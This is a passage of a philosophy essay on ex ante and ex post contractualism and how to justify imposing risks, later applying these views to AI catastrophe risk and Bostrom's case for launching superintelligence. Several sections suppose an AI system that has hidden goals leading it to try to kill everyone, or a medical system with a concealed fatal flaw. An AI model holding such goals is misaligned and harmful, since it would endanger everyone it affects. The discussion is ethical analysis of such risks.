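Steuwer draws on John Broome's work on fairness to explain the moral difference between outcomes that are truly random and outcomes that are merely unknown. Anyone who misses out on a scarce good has some complaint, but she has a stronger one if she could never have received it. We can tell the loser of a random lottery that she could have won. If the prize goes to whoever has the earliest birthday in the year, we can't tell the losers this, even if nobody knew anyone's birthday beforehand. Steuwer thinks the same holds for burdens, such as being drafted to fight in Vietnam. Otsuka doubts that truly random lotteries exist,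 but he agrees that they would be fairer if they did.

Steuwer uses the bomber pilots to show that this difference also matters before anyone acts. In his variation on that unconfirmed story, nobody knows which planes lack the fuel to return, and 50 of every 100 pilots would die instead of the usual 75. Frick's view may permit this plan, and the ex post view would permit it because it lowers the expected number of deaths. Steuwer says only his own view condemns it. Under the plan, when the order comes, half the pilots are certain to die, whereas on ordinary missions every pilot has a real one-in-four chance of surviving.

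Steuwer argues that drawing truly random lots first would not help, because the order to fly would still have to pass Frick's decomposition test. Nir Eyal suggests that we are troubled because the commanders, rather than the enemy, would be killing the pilots. Steuwer replies that he would object just as much if saboteurs had left some planes short of fuel and the commanders could call them back but didn't.

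Even so, the example is weak support. The plan would save 25 more pilots out of every 100, and every pilot would have had reason to want it before the draw. If a real base did refuse the plan, it may have done so because of morale.

Steuwer's view does better with Rüger's hostages, where it gives the verdict that Rüger wanted and Frick's view couldn't give. The person in the ordinary glass box is doomed if the villain shoots at it, so Steuwer's principles protect that person whether or not anyone can see inside.

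Medicines are a harder case, such as Steuwer's example of a vaccine that prevents a two-month limp but kills one person in four million. If the deaths come from random mutations, the victims are luckless and each person has only a tiny complaint. If they come from a genetic predisposition, the victims are doomed and each has the full complaint of someone facing death. Steuwer accepts that the biological mechanism matters in this way. But he also says that it is intuitively permissible to vaccinate people against a nonfatal disease despite the risk of a lethal allergic reaction, and he contrasts such reactions with random accidents. If the people who would react already have the allergy before the injection, his view seems to forbid a vaccination he considers clearly permissible.

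### How much of the world is random?

If the laws of physics settle everything in advance, every victim was certain to be harmed, and the view might forbid driving and flying. Steuwer answers that chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. A coin might land heads if someone flips it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons, and tails if she uses slightly more. But nobody can choose a force that precisely. She can only choose to flip the coin, and the history of people and coins, described at that level, doesn't settle how it will land. He thinks this is the level that counts, because morality is supposed to guide the choices people actually have. Traffic, construction and aviation accidents are then matters of real chance, and he can permit all three activities without adding up different people's complaints.

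This is an attractive result, but it raises a problem about genes. A description at the level of people and coins leaves out an undetected gene just as it leaves out the exact force of a flip. If the force doesn't settle the outcome in the relevant sense, it is unclear why the gene does. Steuwer could say that a gene is a lasting feature of the person while the force is a passing feature of the flip, but he would then have to explain why that difference should matter to the person who dies.

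Whether a risk counts as objective or epistemic can also depend on when we assess it. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, imagines a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers, aimed at someone after the cylinder has been spun. There was a real chance before the spin, but now the position of the bullet is settled. Steuwer assesses the risk at the moment of action, which gives a definite answer. But it also means that pulling the trigger of this revolver differs morally from pulling the trigger of one that spins its own cylinder, although the chance of a shot looks like one in six either way.

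Zameska prefers to distinguish people we know exist from people who may not. Suppose we must either fire the revolver or destroy an opaque box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska says that on the ex post view we should destroy the box. If we fire the revolver and the box turns out to be empty, there was nobody whose complaint could justify endangering the person in front of us. The argument seems to apply even if the box might hold a hundred people. Zameska concedes that this looks implausible and that some readers may take it as an objection to contractualism itself.

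Steuwer has his own difficulty with numbers. If the wheel over California drops ten balls, each person's risk is still only one in four million, so the government must still spare Bob's leg and let ten people die. Many people would make all three of these judgments:

- Sparing forty million people a two-month limp is worth about ten chance deaths from a vaccine.
- Saving ten people's lives matters more than saving Bob's leg.
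- Saving Bob's leg matters more than sparing forty million people a two-month limp.

Together they form a circle. Steuwer breaks it by rejecting the judgment about ten lives and Bob's leg, at least when the ten deaths come from a wheel. He says the choice there is between one man's leg and a very small reduction in risk for each of many people. He also says that if enough people would die, preventing a catastrophe can override what we owe to an individual, much as most defenders of rights allow exceptions in extreme cases. Frick makes a similar point about Gareth and the million miners.

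### When prospects depend on descriptions

If the same person can be certain to die under one description and almost certainly safe under another, it is unclear what it means for a policy to be better for each person in expectation. Steuwer illustrates this with a case adapted from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. A doctor has two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease *x* and the other has disease *y*, but the doctor doesn't know which has which, and she must give them both the same treatment. If she thinks of them as Deborah and Eric, their prospects are identical and their interests seem to agree. If she thinks of them as the patient with *x* and the patient with *y*, their interests conflict over any treatment that helps one at the other's expense. Steuwer thinks the doctor should see the case as a conflict, because she knows that the two patients' interests do conflict.

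Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argued that such cases leave ex ante Pareto ill defined. A later paper, *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, gives a numerical example. A doctor, Penelope, has one dose of medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose would give a patient 10 units of well-being, half a dose 4, and no dose 0. The receptionist says that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will be late. Penelope knows that these are her two patients, but she thinks Ms Smith is equally likely to be Alice or Belinda. She can give the whole dose to Ms Smith or split it between the two patients.

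| Expected well-being | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

First come, first served is better for Alice and for Belinda but much worse for Ms Jones, even though Ms Jones is either Alice or Belinda. The paper's title refers to the logician Gottlob Frege, who noticed that people can believe different things about one object if they know it by two names and don't realize that both names belong to it.

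Mahtani shows that almost any uncertainty is enough for this to happen, not only cases where receptionists use surnames. If a coin has rolled under the sofa, we can speak of "the person who is Chris if the coin landed heads and Dom if it landed tails". This description picks out a real person, even though it sounds contrived, and we could give that person an ordinary name. We might even learn more about that person than we know about Chris or Dom. Mahtani therefore sees no principled way to rule such descriptions out.

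One could respond that a policy is better for everyone if it is better under at least one set of descriptions. Mahtani shows that this practically turns ex ante Pareto into utilitarianism. Suppose a policy gives six people 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 units. Using an unseen die roll, we can invent six descriptions, each equally likely to pick out any of the six people. Under each description, the person expects a sixth of the total, or 2 units. Another policy with a larger total will be better for all six under descriptions like these, however unevenly it distributes the benefits.

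Mahtani's fix requires a policy to be better under *every* set of descriptions that picks out each person exactly once. First come, first served fails this test because it is worse for Ms Jones.

The repaired principle also seems to stop supporting Frick's chancy vaccine, though Mahtani doesn't discuss that case. We can describe the million children by how well they will do, from the worst-off to the best-off. Under the chancy vaccine, "the worst-off child" is practically certain to die, while under the paralyzing vaccine that child would live with a paralyzed leg. Steuwer used the same rankings to construct complaints for ex post contractualists. So the principle that was originally the main support for the ex ante view now gives ex post contractualists much of what they wanted.

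Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that the repair goes too far. Suppose a doctor has one dose for two patients, and half a dose would do almost nothing, so the doctor tosses a fair coin to decide who gets it all. This gives both patients much better prospects than splitting the dose, and it is fair. But if we call the winner "Ms Lucky" and the loser "Ms Unlucky", the coin toss is worse for Ms Unlucky, and ex ante Pareto no longer recommends it. Mahtani (2024), in *Replies to commentators*, agrees that the repaired principle settles fewer cases than we might expect, but replies that we can't simply keep the old principle because it was incoherent.

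One of Mahtani's own examples is still more troubling. Neil will have 15 units of well-being whatever we do. Martha can have 4 units for certain or an even chance of 9 or 0, which is worth 4.5. Only Martha is affected and the gamble is slightly better for her. But take the person who is Neil if the gamble succeeds and Martha if it fails. That person expects

1/2 × 15 + 1/2 × 0 = 7.5

units if we gamble and 9.5 if we play safe. The repaired principle therefore doesn't recommend the gamble. Mahtani accepts this, but it is hard to see why Neil's existence should affect what is best for Martha.

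In *One-by-One* (2020), the thesis that his article comes from, Steuwer offers a less drastic solution, which is that Mahtani's problem arises only for epistemic risk. If a truly random coin is still in the doctor's pocket, "Ms Unlucky" doesn't yet refer to anyone, so we needn't consider her prospects, but the name does refer to someone if the coin has already landed. This view would allow Bovens's coin toss and still treat the patients with diseases *x* and *y* as having conflicting interests. Steuwer adds that when one person's gain is another's loss, each has a further complaint about the risk that someone will gain at her expense. That complaint might rule out a gamble that improves everyone's prospects only slightly, but not one with a large benefit. These verdicts seem better than those of Mahtani's repair, though they depend on whether we can tell real chance from ignorance.

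How people are described makes no difference when they are all in the same position. If a gamble has a 50% chance of leaving both Harry and Ian at 9 and a 50% chance of leaving both at 0, each expects 4.5 however he is described, and the repaired principle still ranks the gamble above a certain 4 for each.

### Counting both the harm and the risk

Suikkanen tries to combine the ex ante and ex post views. On his view, which he calls risk-acknowledging ex post contractualism, people look back on the lives they have led under a principle and complain about both the harm they suffered and the risks they had to live with. If the gun fires in Lenman's game of Russian roulette, Smith can object to being shot and to having been put in such danger. Contractualists may add these complaints together because both belong to Smith.

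In Frick's vaccine case, a child given the paralyzing vaccine is certain to end up with a paralyzed leg, while a child who dies after the chancy vaccine had only a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying. Suikkanen says that if risk counts heavily enough, the complaint against the paralyzing vaccine is stronger, so the officials may use the chancy one.

He doesn't say how heavily that is, but Rüger's scale gives an idea. Let death count for 10 points and a paralyzed leg for 2, measure each risk by its expected harm, and multiply the risks by a weight *w*. The complaint against the paralyzing vaccine is stronger if

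2 + 2*w* > 10 + 0.01*w*,

which means that *w* must be slightly more than 4. So the certainty of having a paralyzed leg must count four times as much as the leg itself. It is odd to count it again at all, since a child who was sure to lose the use of a leg has hardly suffered a second misfortune.

Milder diseases need much larger weights. If the limp is a loss of a hundredth of a point, *w* has to be about 1,000 before the vaccine against it is acceptable. A weight that large also affects other cases, because Suikkanen measures risk mainly by how often people in general end up in each position. Suppose, in the case of the twenty-six hostages, that Zeta is in plain view in the ordinary box. Under a principle of shooting at the ordinary box, each person's expected loss is 10/26, or about 0.38 points. Under a principle of shooting at the heavy boxes, it is about 0.48. Once *w* exceeds 99, this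 small difference outweighs the difference between Zeta's loss of 10 points and anyone else's loss of at most 0.5. With a weight that permits the vaccine, the villain would therefore have to kill a woman everyone can see to spare twenty-five others a lesser injury. Suikkanen could let the weight vary from one kind of risk to another, but he would need a reason to do so.

Suikkanen also claims that his view doesn't permit choosing people by lottery for fatal medical experiments. But the burden of living under risk counts in favor of that scheme, since it lowers everyone's overall risk of an early death. Somebody dies whether or not the government adopts it, so the harms suffered are equally bad either way. The only remaining objections are the victims' pain and loss of autonomy, which Suikkanen assumes are enough to reject the scheme. They may be, but ex ante and ex post contractualists could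 both appeal to them without saying anything new about risk.

Suikkanen's treatment of Gareth, the trapped miner, is more original. People assure one another that they will help in an emergency, so if the rescuers leave Gareth to die, he can complain about a broken assurance as well as his death. This decides the case in his favor when there are 100 other miners. When there are a million, Suikkanen thinks each miner who later dies can complain of having lived under a dangerous principle, and that this outweighs Gareth's extra complaint. But each miner's own risk changes by the same amount however many miners there are, so to get different answers, Suikkanen has to consider all the other cases that a general principle would govern. A society that always rescued identified people, even when this led to tens of thousands of later deaths, would be dangerous for everyone.

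Suikkanen says that because we can stipulate how much risks count, some version of his view will match the right answers, whatever they are. He presents this as a strength, and it does protect the view from counterexamples. But until we have an independent reason to choose one weight, we can't use the view to decide what to do, and a weight that gives the right answer about the vaccines may give the wrong one about the hostages.

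### When the danger is settled at launch

Steuwer doesn't write about AI, so applying his view to it is an inference. Suppose developers have finished training a system and think there is a 10% chance that it has goals that would lead it to try to kill everyone. If training has fixed those goals, the 10% is epistemic, like the risk from an undetected gene. Some objective chance may remain, since the success of an attempt might depend on what operators happen to do or which safeguards happen to work. If an attempt would have an objective 50% chance of success, then at launch each person faces either a 50% objective risk of death or no risk from this source, and nobody knows which.

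In Dust, Steuwer's view is stricter than Frick's because the officials know that someone is doomed. The developers don't know that anyone is. Either everyone is in danger or no one is, and describing a person in another way gives no more information about her danger than naming her does. Steuwer rejects theories on which an act is wrong because of facts the agent couldn't have known, so he would presumably have to average the two possibilities. Each person's complaint would then reflect a 5% risk, as it would on Frick's view.

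Steuwer might still object to how the developers defend the launch. He holds that hypothetical consent to a risk has no moral weight if people would give it only because they don't know some settled fact. If the system does have murderous goals, people would accept the odds only because they don't know about those goals. But if it doesn't, better-informed people would accept the launch too, and Steuwer doesn't say how much moral weight hypothetical consent has when nobody can tell whether the system has such goals.

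His view makes a clearer difference when an AI system endangers some people and not others. If a medical system has a hidden flaw that will lead it to give fatal advice to patients with a rare condition, those patients are doomed, and each has a full complaint even if nobody can identify them. If the same number of patients would instead die because the system fails at random moments, they are luckless, and each has only a small complaint. Developers would therefore need a much stronger justification for releasing the system with the hidden flaw.

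The timing problem returns here. Suppose random steps in training determine which patients such a flaw will harm. Before training, every patient has a small but real chance of being harmed, but afterwards particular patients are certain to be harmed if the system is released. Developers who pause before release must justify the release to those patients and can't rely on the good odds that everyone had earlier. If they instead set the system to be released automatically when training ends, their only decision comes while everyone still has a real chance of escaping harm. Steuwer's principles then seem to treat the automatic release more leniently, even though pausing would give the developers time to look for the flaw.

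## Does it matter whether everyone dies together?

The flawed medical system would kill some patients and leave the rest unharmed. Ex ante and ex post contractualists disagree much less about a catastrophe that would kill everyone. If either everyone dies or no one does, the chance that somebody will die equals each person's own chance of dying. An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints by the chance that somebody will die therefore gets the same result as an ex ante contractualist, who discounts them by each person's own chance.

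### The gas over California

Steuwer makes the point with *Gas*, a case in which the government instead stops the comet by releasing a gas that will drift to California. The gas has a one in forty million chance of reacting with another substance there and becoming toxic, which would kill all forty million residents. Otherwise it will harm nobody. The reaction is a matter of real chance, so nobody is doomed beforehand. Each Californian's risk is one in forty million and the expected number of deaths is one, as with the roulette wheel and the guns.

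The difference shows up when we rank the Californians from worst off to best off. The worst-off Californian is certain to die from the wheel and has a 63% chance of dying from the guns. With the gas, the worst-off Californian has a one in forty million chance of dying, and so does the best-off, because either everyone dies or no one does. On the scale that counts death as 10 and Bob Johnson's leg as 2, the complaint against the gas is worth a quarter of a millionth of a point. A contractualist who follows Otsuka's discounting rule would let Bob lose his leg to protect California from the wheel or the guns, but has to spare his leg and release the gas.

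When everyone would die together, the size of the population also stops mattering under the discounting rule. The chemical in the groundwater was acceptable for one county but not for the whole state, because covering more people made at least one death more likely. A gas cloud is no more likely to turn toxic if more people live under it, so the rule gives the same answer for a village, for California and for the world. This removes one inconsistency, but only because the rule ignores how many people would die.

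### Eight billion people at 1% risk

Suppose that each of the world's eight billion people faces a 1% risk of death from some policy. This could come about in two ways:

- *Together*: there is a 1% chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does.
- *Scattered*: exactly 80 million people die, and a truly random draw picks them.

The expected number of deaths is 80 million either way, since 1% of eight billion is 80 million. (If each person instead ran an independent 1% risk, the death toll would almost certainly be within 30,000 of 80 million, so that case is practically the same as Scattered.)

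Each person has a 1% risk of death in both cases, so ex ante contractualists find the same complaint in both. Ex post contractualists disagree among themselves. The table shows the strongest complaint against each policy, compared with doing nothing, under the ex ante view and under each of the four ways of counting a possible victim.

| How the complaint counts | Together | Scattered |
|---|---|---|
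| In full, if someone might die | 10 | 10 |
| In full, but only if someone is certain to die | 0.1 | 10 |
| Discounted by the chance that someone will die | 0.1 | 10 |
| In full, if someone will in fact die | 10 or 0, depending on what happens | 10 |
| Discounted by each person's own chance | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The second row gives 0.1 for Together because Reibetanz Moreau uses each person's own risk when it isn't certain that anyone will die. Steuwer's objective version of the ex ante view also gives 0.1 in both cases, as long as the draw hasn't happened yet. If the 80 million names have already been drawn and sealed in an envelope, those people are certain to die, and each has a complaint of 10.

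These numbers make a large practical difference. Suppose that everyone has 40 years left to live and that the policy gives each survivor some extra years. An ex ante contractualist accepts either policy if

0.99 × benefit > 0.01 × 40 years,

so the benefit must be worth more than about 148 days. An ex post contractualist who discounts by the chance that someone will die sets the same threshold for Together. For Scattered, the benefit has to reach about 40 years, as it did when one person in a thousand was going to die. The threshold is roughly a hundred times higher, although no individual's prospects have changed.

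Most people would probably rank the two policies the other way round, because Together might end humanity. That concern is mainly about future generations and everything else that would end with us, not about what happens to any of the eight billion. A contractualist who shares it has to account for it separately from the comparison of complaints, as Frick does.

### When nobody gains from another person's death

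The argument that best supports ex post contractualism also gives ex post contractualists a good reason to treat Together more leniently. Teresa rejected the risky medicine because she knew that, with full information, she would side with whichever boy turned out to be unlucky. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that this argument "has no bite" when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated.

We can see why by changing the risky medicine so that it has an equal chance of giving both boys perfect sight or leaving both at 0.65. Each boy still expects 0.825, against 0.8 from the equal medicine. If Teresa knew that the risky medicine would give both boys perfect sight, she would choose it, and if she knew that it would leave them at 0.65, she would choose the equal one. She can't tell in advance which choice she would make with full information, so the principle gives her no advice, even though the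 boys' fully informed guardians would always agree with each other.

Fleurbaey's method of scoring outcomes does give advice here, and it favors the gamble. When both boys end up at the same level, the outcome's score is simply that level, so the risky medicine averages

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.825

and beats the equal medicine. When the boys' fates were opposed, the same medicine scored only 0.75, because every outcome left one boy far behind the other. So an egalitarian who looks at outcomes agrees with ex ante Pareto whenever everyone is sure to end up equally well off.

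The same reasoning applies to an AI system that would either kill everyone or benefit everyone equally. Eight billion fully informed guardians would either all demand the system or all forbid it. So nobody could say to the developers, "You should have known that someone in my position would object while the others benefited."

In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) connect this difference with the separateness of persons. They criticize the *priority view*, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how anyone else is doing. Someone with this view gives extra weight to Adam's bad outcome even when he is the only person affected, and so might refuse him a gamble that is in his interest. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it is reasonable to choose what is best for Adam in expectation when only his well-being is at stake.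 Different considerations apply when a second person is involved, because one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss.

Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, replies that the priority view is a plausible response to the separateness of persons. He suggests that it neglects, at most, the unity of the individual, the fact that one person's possible gains and losses belong to a single life. *The priority view*, which responds to the same attack, holds that the badly off matter because they are worse off than they could have been, not because they are worse off than others.

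This dispute affects how we judge the two policies for eight billion people. On the priority view, a death counts the same whether or not others die too, so Together and Scattered are equally bad. A person who gives double weight to the loss of 40 years would require a benefit of about 295 days from either policy. If Otsuka and Voorhoeve are right, Scattered has a further fault, because it leaves 7.92 billion people with a modest benefit and 80 million dead, and the benefit to the living does nothing for the dead. Together has no outcome in which some people benefit while others die. Each person risks a worse future for the chance of a better one of her own, as a patient does when she agrees to an operation.

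So the separateness of persons gives us a reason to object to Scattered but not to Together. That doesn't show, however, that Together is acceptable. The patient agrees to her operation, while most people would have no say in the policy. And if the catastrophe happened, nobody would receive any of the benefits that were supposed to justify the risk.

This reasoning also doesn't explain the verdict on the gas. In that case, releasing the gas saves Bob Johnson's leg but puts the Californians at risk. The full-information argument again doesn't settle what to do, since we would protect California if we knew that the gas would turn toxic and protect Bob if we knew that it wouldn't. But under the discounting rule, we should release the gas, and an ex post contractualist can't defend this by saying that everyone's interests coincide.

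### Equal expected losses

Steuwer presents the gas case as a problem for ex post contractualists. He thinks they should want to discount complaints by the chance that someone will be harmed, since otherwise they couldn't handle cases like the guns. He thinks they should also accept a principle he calls Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, on which we should treat two cases alike if they differ only in how the same expected loss is distributed across possible outcomes. Dying is just as bad for the person who dies however many others die, so it seems arbitrary to give less weight to deaths that happen together.

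Ex post contractualists can't keep both discounting and equal treatment. If they discount, they must treat the gas as a trivial risk, and Together as a hundredth as objectionable as Scattered. If they insist on equal treatment, they must add up forty million tiny complaints about the gas, which seems no different from adding up the football viewers' irritation. Steuwer concludes that they should keep discounting and give up equal treatment. They then lose one of their best arguments against the ex ante view, that it neglects statistical victims, because they also neglect the gas's possible victims.

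Victor Tadros, who gives special weight to the first death, would be less troubled by this. If his reasoning extends to large numbers, it favors Together, which has a 99% chance of killing nobody. But his view is harder to accept as the numbers grow. The claim that two deaths are less than twice as hard to justify as one is more plausible than the claim that 7,999,999,999 further deaths add almost nothing.

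To see how much the discounting rule depends on everyone living or dying together, suppose the world is divided into isolated regions of equal size, each with its own AI system that has an independent 1% chance of killing everyone there. Each person's risk remains 1% and the expected number of deaths remains 80 million, however many regions there are.

| Number of regions | Chance that someone dies | Strongest complaint after discounting |
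|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 63% | 6.3 |
| 500 | 99% | 9.9 |

Under the rule, developers could make the 500 systems about a hundred times easier to justify by linking them so that they all fail at once. Some difference makes sense, because when the regions are separate, survivors in one benefit from a policy that has killed everyone in another. But it is harder to believe that linking the systems removes 99% of the objection.

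A direct choice between policies gives a worse result. Suppose we must either kill one person, picked at random from all eight billion, or take a gamble with a 49% chance of killing everyone. Rüger's version of the discounting rule compares the expected strongest complaint against each option. If we gamble, people who would otherwise have lived lose 10 with a probability of 49%, which gives 4.9. If we kill the one person, that person loses 10 unless the gamble would have killed them anyway, which gives

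0.51 × 10 = 5.1.

The rule therefore requires us to gamble, even though we should expect the gamble to kill 3.92 billion people. All eight billion people would choose the other option, which gives each of them a one-in-eight-billion risk of dying instead of a 49% risk.

This objection is convincing against any rule that counts only the strongest complaint in each outcome, but it doesn't discredit the whole ex post approach. Fleurbaey's scores count everyone's well-being, giving extra weight to the worst off. Unless that weight is extreme, a world that has lost one person scores almost as high as a world that has lost nobody, and therefore much higher than an even chance of losing everyone. An ex post contractualist could also refuse to discount complaints at all, and then use the number of people affected to break ties between equally strong complaints, as Scanlon once did. That would save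 the eight billion, but it would bring back the problem that a remote chance of killing a bystander outweighs the loss of Bob's leg.

### Can ex post contractualists add up the small complaints?

Steuwer considers fixing this by multiplying each discounted complaint by the number of people who would be equally affected. This restores equal treatment, because eight billion complaints of 0.1 and 80 million complaints of 10 both come to 800 million. But the rule would also multiply the football viewers' irritation by their number, so with enough viewers, Jones would have to be left where he was.

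A viewer's complaint is small because missing part of a match is a small loss, while a Californian's is small only because a very great loss is unlikely. Perhaps a contractualist could use this difference to argue that small risks of death are still relevant when someone else's leg is at stake, and so add up, while a viewer's annoyance is irrelevant when a man is in agony.

Steuwer replies that anyone who accepts this distinction can apply it to each person's own risk of death. Ex ante contractualists could therefore use it to protect the Californians from the wheel and the guns, which would leave less reason to prefer the ex post view. Steuwer also argues that the distinction fails to deliver equal treatment. Suppose that missing fifteen minutes of the match is as bad for one viewer as a one in forty million risk of death. A million viewers should then prevail over a single person who faces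 that risk, so the viewers' complaints must add up when they compete with small risks. But then enough viewers could also prevail over forty million people who each face that risk, which amounts to one expected death, even though no number of viewers could prevail over Jones.

Steuwer's last reply adapts an example of Kamm's. If we can save only one of two people from death, we shouldn't choose the second just because saving them would also cure a third person's sore throat. Now suppose that saving the first would require an ambulance, which has a tiny chance of killing somebody on the way. If tiny risks of death were always relevant, we would have to save the person who didn't need the ambulance. Steuwer thinks it is more consistent to treat equally strong complaints alike, whether they come from a small harm or from a small risk of a great one.

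Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, takes the other side. In the main example, a hundred Texans face certain death, and there is a one in ten thousand chance that all eight million New Yorkers will be killed. We can either save the Texans or remove the risk to New York. Protecting New York saves 800 lives in expectation, but the usual ex ante and ex post views both imply that we should save the Texans, because they discount each New Yorker's complaint to a ten-thousandth of a death.

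Francis considers a lottery that will definitely kill 800 of New York's eight million people, picked at random, unless we let one Californian die instead. Surely we should stop the lottery, so each New Yorker's one in ten thousand risk must be relevant to the Californian's certain death. Francis then argues that whether a person's claim is relevant can't depend on what happens to others on the same side, because that would fail to treat people as separate individuals. Each New Yorker's risk stays the same if all the deaths are put into a single unlikely outcome. So each claim is still relevant, the eight million claims add up, and we should protect New York.

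This argument would make Together and Scattered equally objectionable, because each person's claim is the same in both. But as Steuwer predicted, it doesn't lead back to the ex post view. Francis measures each claim by the person's own expected loss and uses the size of the possible harm only to decide whether a claim is relevant. A small risk of death can therefore count against a certain death, but such a risk can't make trivial harms irrelevant. Francis accepts that, as a result, we should prevent migraines for everyone in a large enough state rather than prevent the death of one randomly chosen Californian. People who became contractualists because of Jones and the transmitter may find that unacceptable, even though this view still protects Jones.

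### People who may not exist

Zameska rejects equal treatment for a different reason, using the example of a choice between firing a revolver at someone and destroying a box that may have a person inside. Contractualists care about justifying their conduct to people because they value a certain relationship with them. The position of a person in the box is only a way to think about somebody we can't see, and Zameska argues that it has no moral weight if the box is empty.

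Destroying the box is justifiable whether or not anyone is inside, because a person in the box would have no stronger complaint than the person facing the gun. Firing the gun is justifiable only if someone is in the box. Zameska distinguishes the risk of a bad outcome, which is the same for both options, from the risk of acting unjustifiably, which arises only if we fire.

One could object that contractualists judge general principles, not single acts. Over many such choices, as many people would die under a rule of tossing a coin as under a rule of always destroying the box. Zameska replies that the coin-tossing rule would still sometimes require us to do something we couldn't justify to the person in front of us, while the rule of always destroying the box never would.

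This doesn't support the idea that Together is much easier to justify than Scattered. The eight billion people in the example all exist, and each is in the position of the person facing the revolver. Zameska suggests that contractualists might discount a complaint by the chance that somebody occupies the position, so that the complaint from the box would count for a sixth and the complaint about the revolver would count in full. Everyone now alive would then have an undiscounted complaint against a 1% chance of extinction, and an equally strong one against Scattered. The discount would reduce only the complaints of people who may never be born.

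The proposal avoids both the conclusion about linked AI systems and the 49% gamble, but it is very demanding. If a one in forty million risk to an existing person counts as a full complaint about death, the proposal implies, like one version of the ex post view, that nobody may call an ambulance for Bob.

### Many small complaints about a catastrophe

Emma Curran (2025) thinks we should accept that a catastrophe can produce only weak complaints. *Longtermism and aggregation* describes a philanthropist named Arthur who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one in a million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve that risk. In expectation, the research would save 50 lives and the treatment about ten.

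An ex ante contractualist saves the patients, because the research reduces each citizen's risk by only five in ten million. If the citizens' risks were independent, an ex post contractualist would disagree, since about 100 people would die without the research and about 50 with it. But these citizens would all live or die together. As Curran points out, no possible outcome involves 50 or 100 deaths, so Arthur can't tell the patients that he let them die to save 50 others. He would almost certainly have saved nobody. After discounting, the 100 million citizens' complaints each count for five ten-millionths of a death, so each patient's complaint is far stronger.

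Curran isn't surprised that contractualists treat equal expected losses differently. She thinks an expected number of deaths has no moral importance of its own. It is useful when we can use it to predict roughly what will happen, and therefore what we can say to the people affected. This is a reasonable view for a contractualist, but it is a better defense of Arthur than of the 49% gamble, where we should take very seriously the possibility that we will have killed everyone.

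Curran also considers theories that let smaller complaints add up when they are relevant to the larger ones. Her test for relevance is whether a person may refuse to bear the smaller burden when bearing it would spare someone else the larger one. Harry sees a child choking across a road. He obviously has to cross, despite a very small risk that a car will hit and kill him. Curran concludes that tiny risks of death are not relevant to near-certain death, and that even these theories tell Arthur to save the patients.

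The test gives a different answer when the risk is larger. A 1% risk is 20,000 times the reduction that Arthur could buy, and few people would blame Harry for staying on his side of the road if one crossing in a hundred were fatal. By Curran's own test, a complaint about a 1% chance of extinction could therefore be relevant to someone's certain death, and eight billion such complaints could add up. This extends her argument, which is about preventing risks rather than imposing them, but it suggests that her conclusion about tiny improvements to the far future doesn't apply to a company that creates a substantial risk now.

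Contractualists who compare complaints only one against one can't use this. Suppose that an AI system has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of curing a patient who is about to die. The patient would lose 9.9 points in expectation from a ban, while everybody else would lose 0.1 points each from the system. Even if nobody else gained anything, both ex ante contractualists and ex post contractualists who discount would have to side with the patient against the rest of humanity.

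Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, recognizes that results like this might count against contractualism itself. In her example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million residents of a city. An engineering project would protect them, but the same money could instead pay for treatment that would save one man, Donald. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, and governments plainly ought to pay for such things, yet both kinds of contractualist seem required to save Donald.

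Curran's main reply is that we can judge a program of disaster prevention as a whole. A single project will probably save nobody, but a government that prepares for floods, earthquakes and eruptions in many places can be nearly certain of saving some lives eventually. Its program then addresses complaints almost as strong as Donald's. Curran admits that a program with a 70% chance of saving lives still addresses weaker complaints than Donald's, unless contractualists allow some adding up of complaints. She also admits that a government could attach a useless project to a successful program and claim the same justification for it.

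Judging a whole program could make the development of AI look worse. If developers release a hundred systems, each with an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance that one of them does so is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

An ex post contractualist has a much stronger complaint to answer when considering the whole series than when considering each release separately. But the complaint grows just as much for an ex ante contractualist, because anyone who would otherwise live through all hundred releases also has a 63% chance of being killed. As long as every failure would kill everyone, splitting the risk into steps or combining them doesn't bring back the disagreement between the two views.

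## Would AI leave every person better off in expectation?

When a catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, ex ante contractualists and ex post contractualists who discount complaints by probability can agree to run the risk, but only if doing so leaves each person better off in expectation. Bostrom has done the most to argue that building superintelligence could meet this condition. He considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work.

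### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies often make. His patient has advanced heart disease and can expect to live several more months. A bypass operation might kill her at once, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. The rest of us will also die, though usually not as soon. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what we wanted might cure diseases and reverse aging.

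His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

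(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* must be below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, *x* would have to be below 33%.

The general formula includes quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life in each case. Launching is better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

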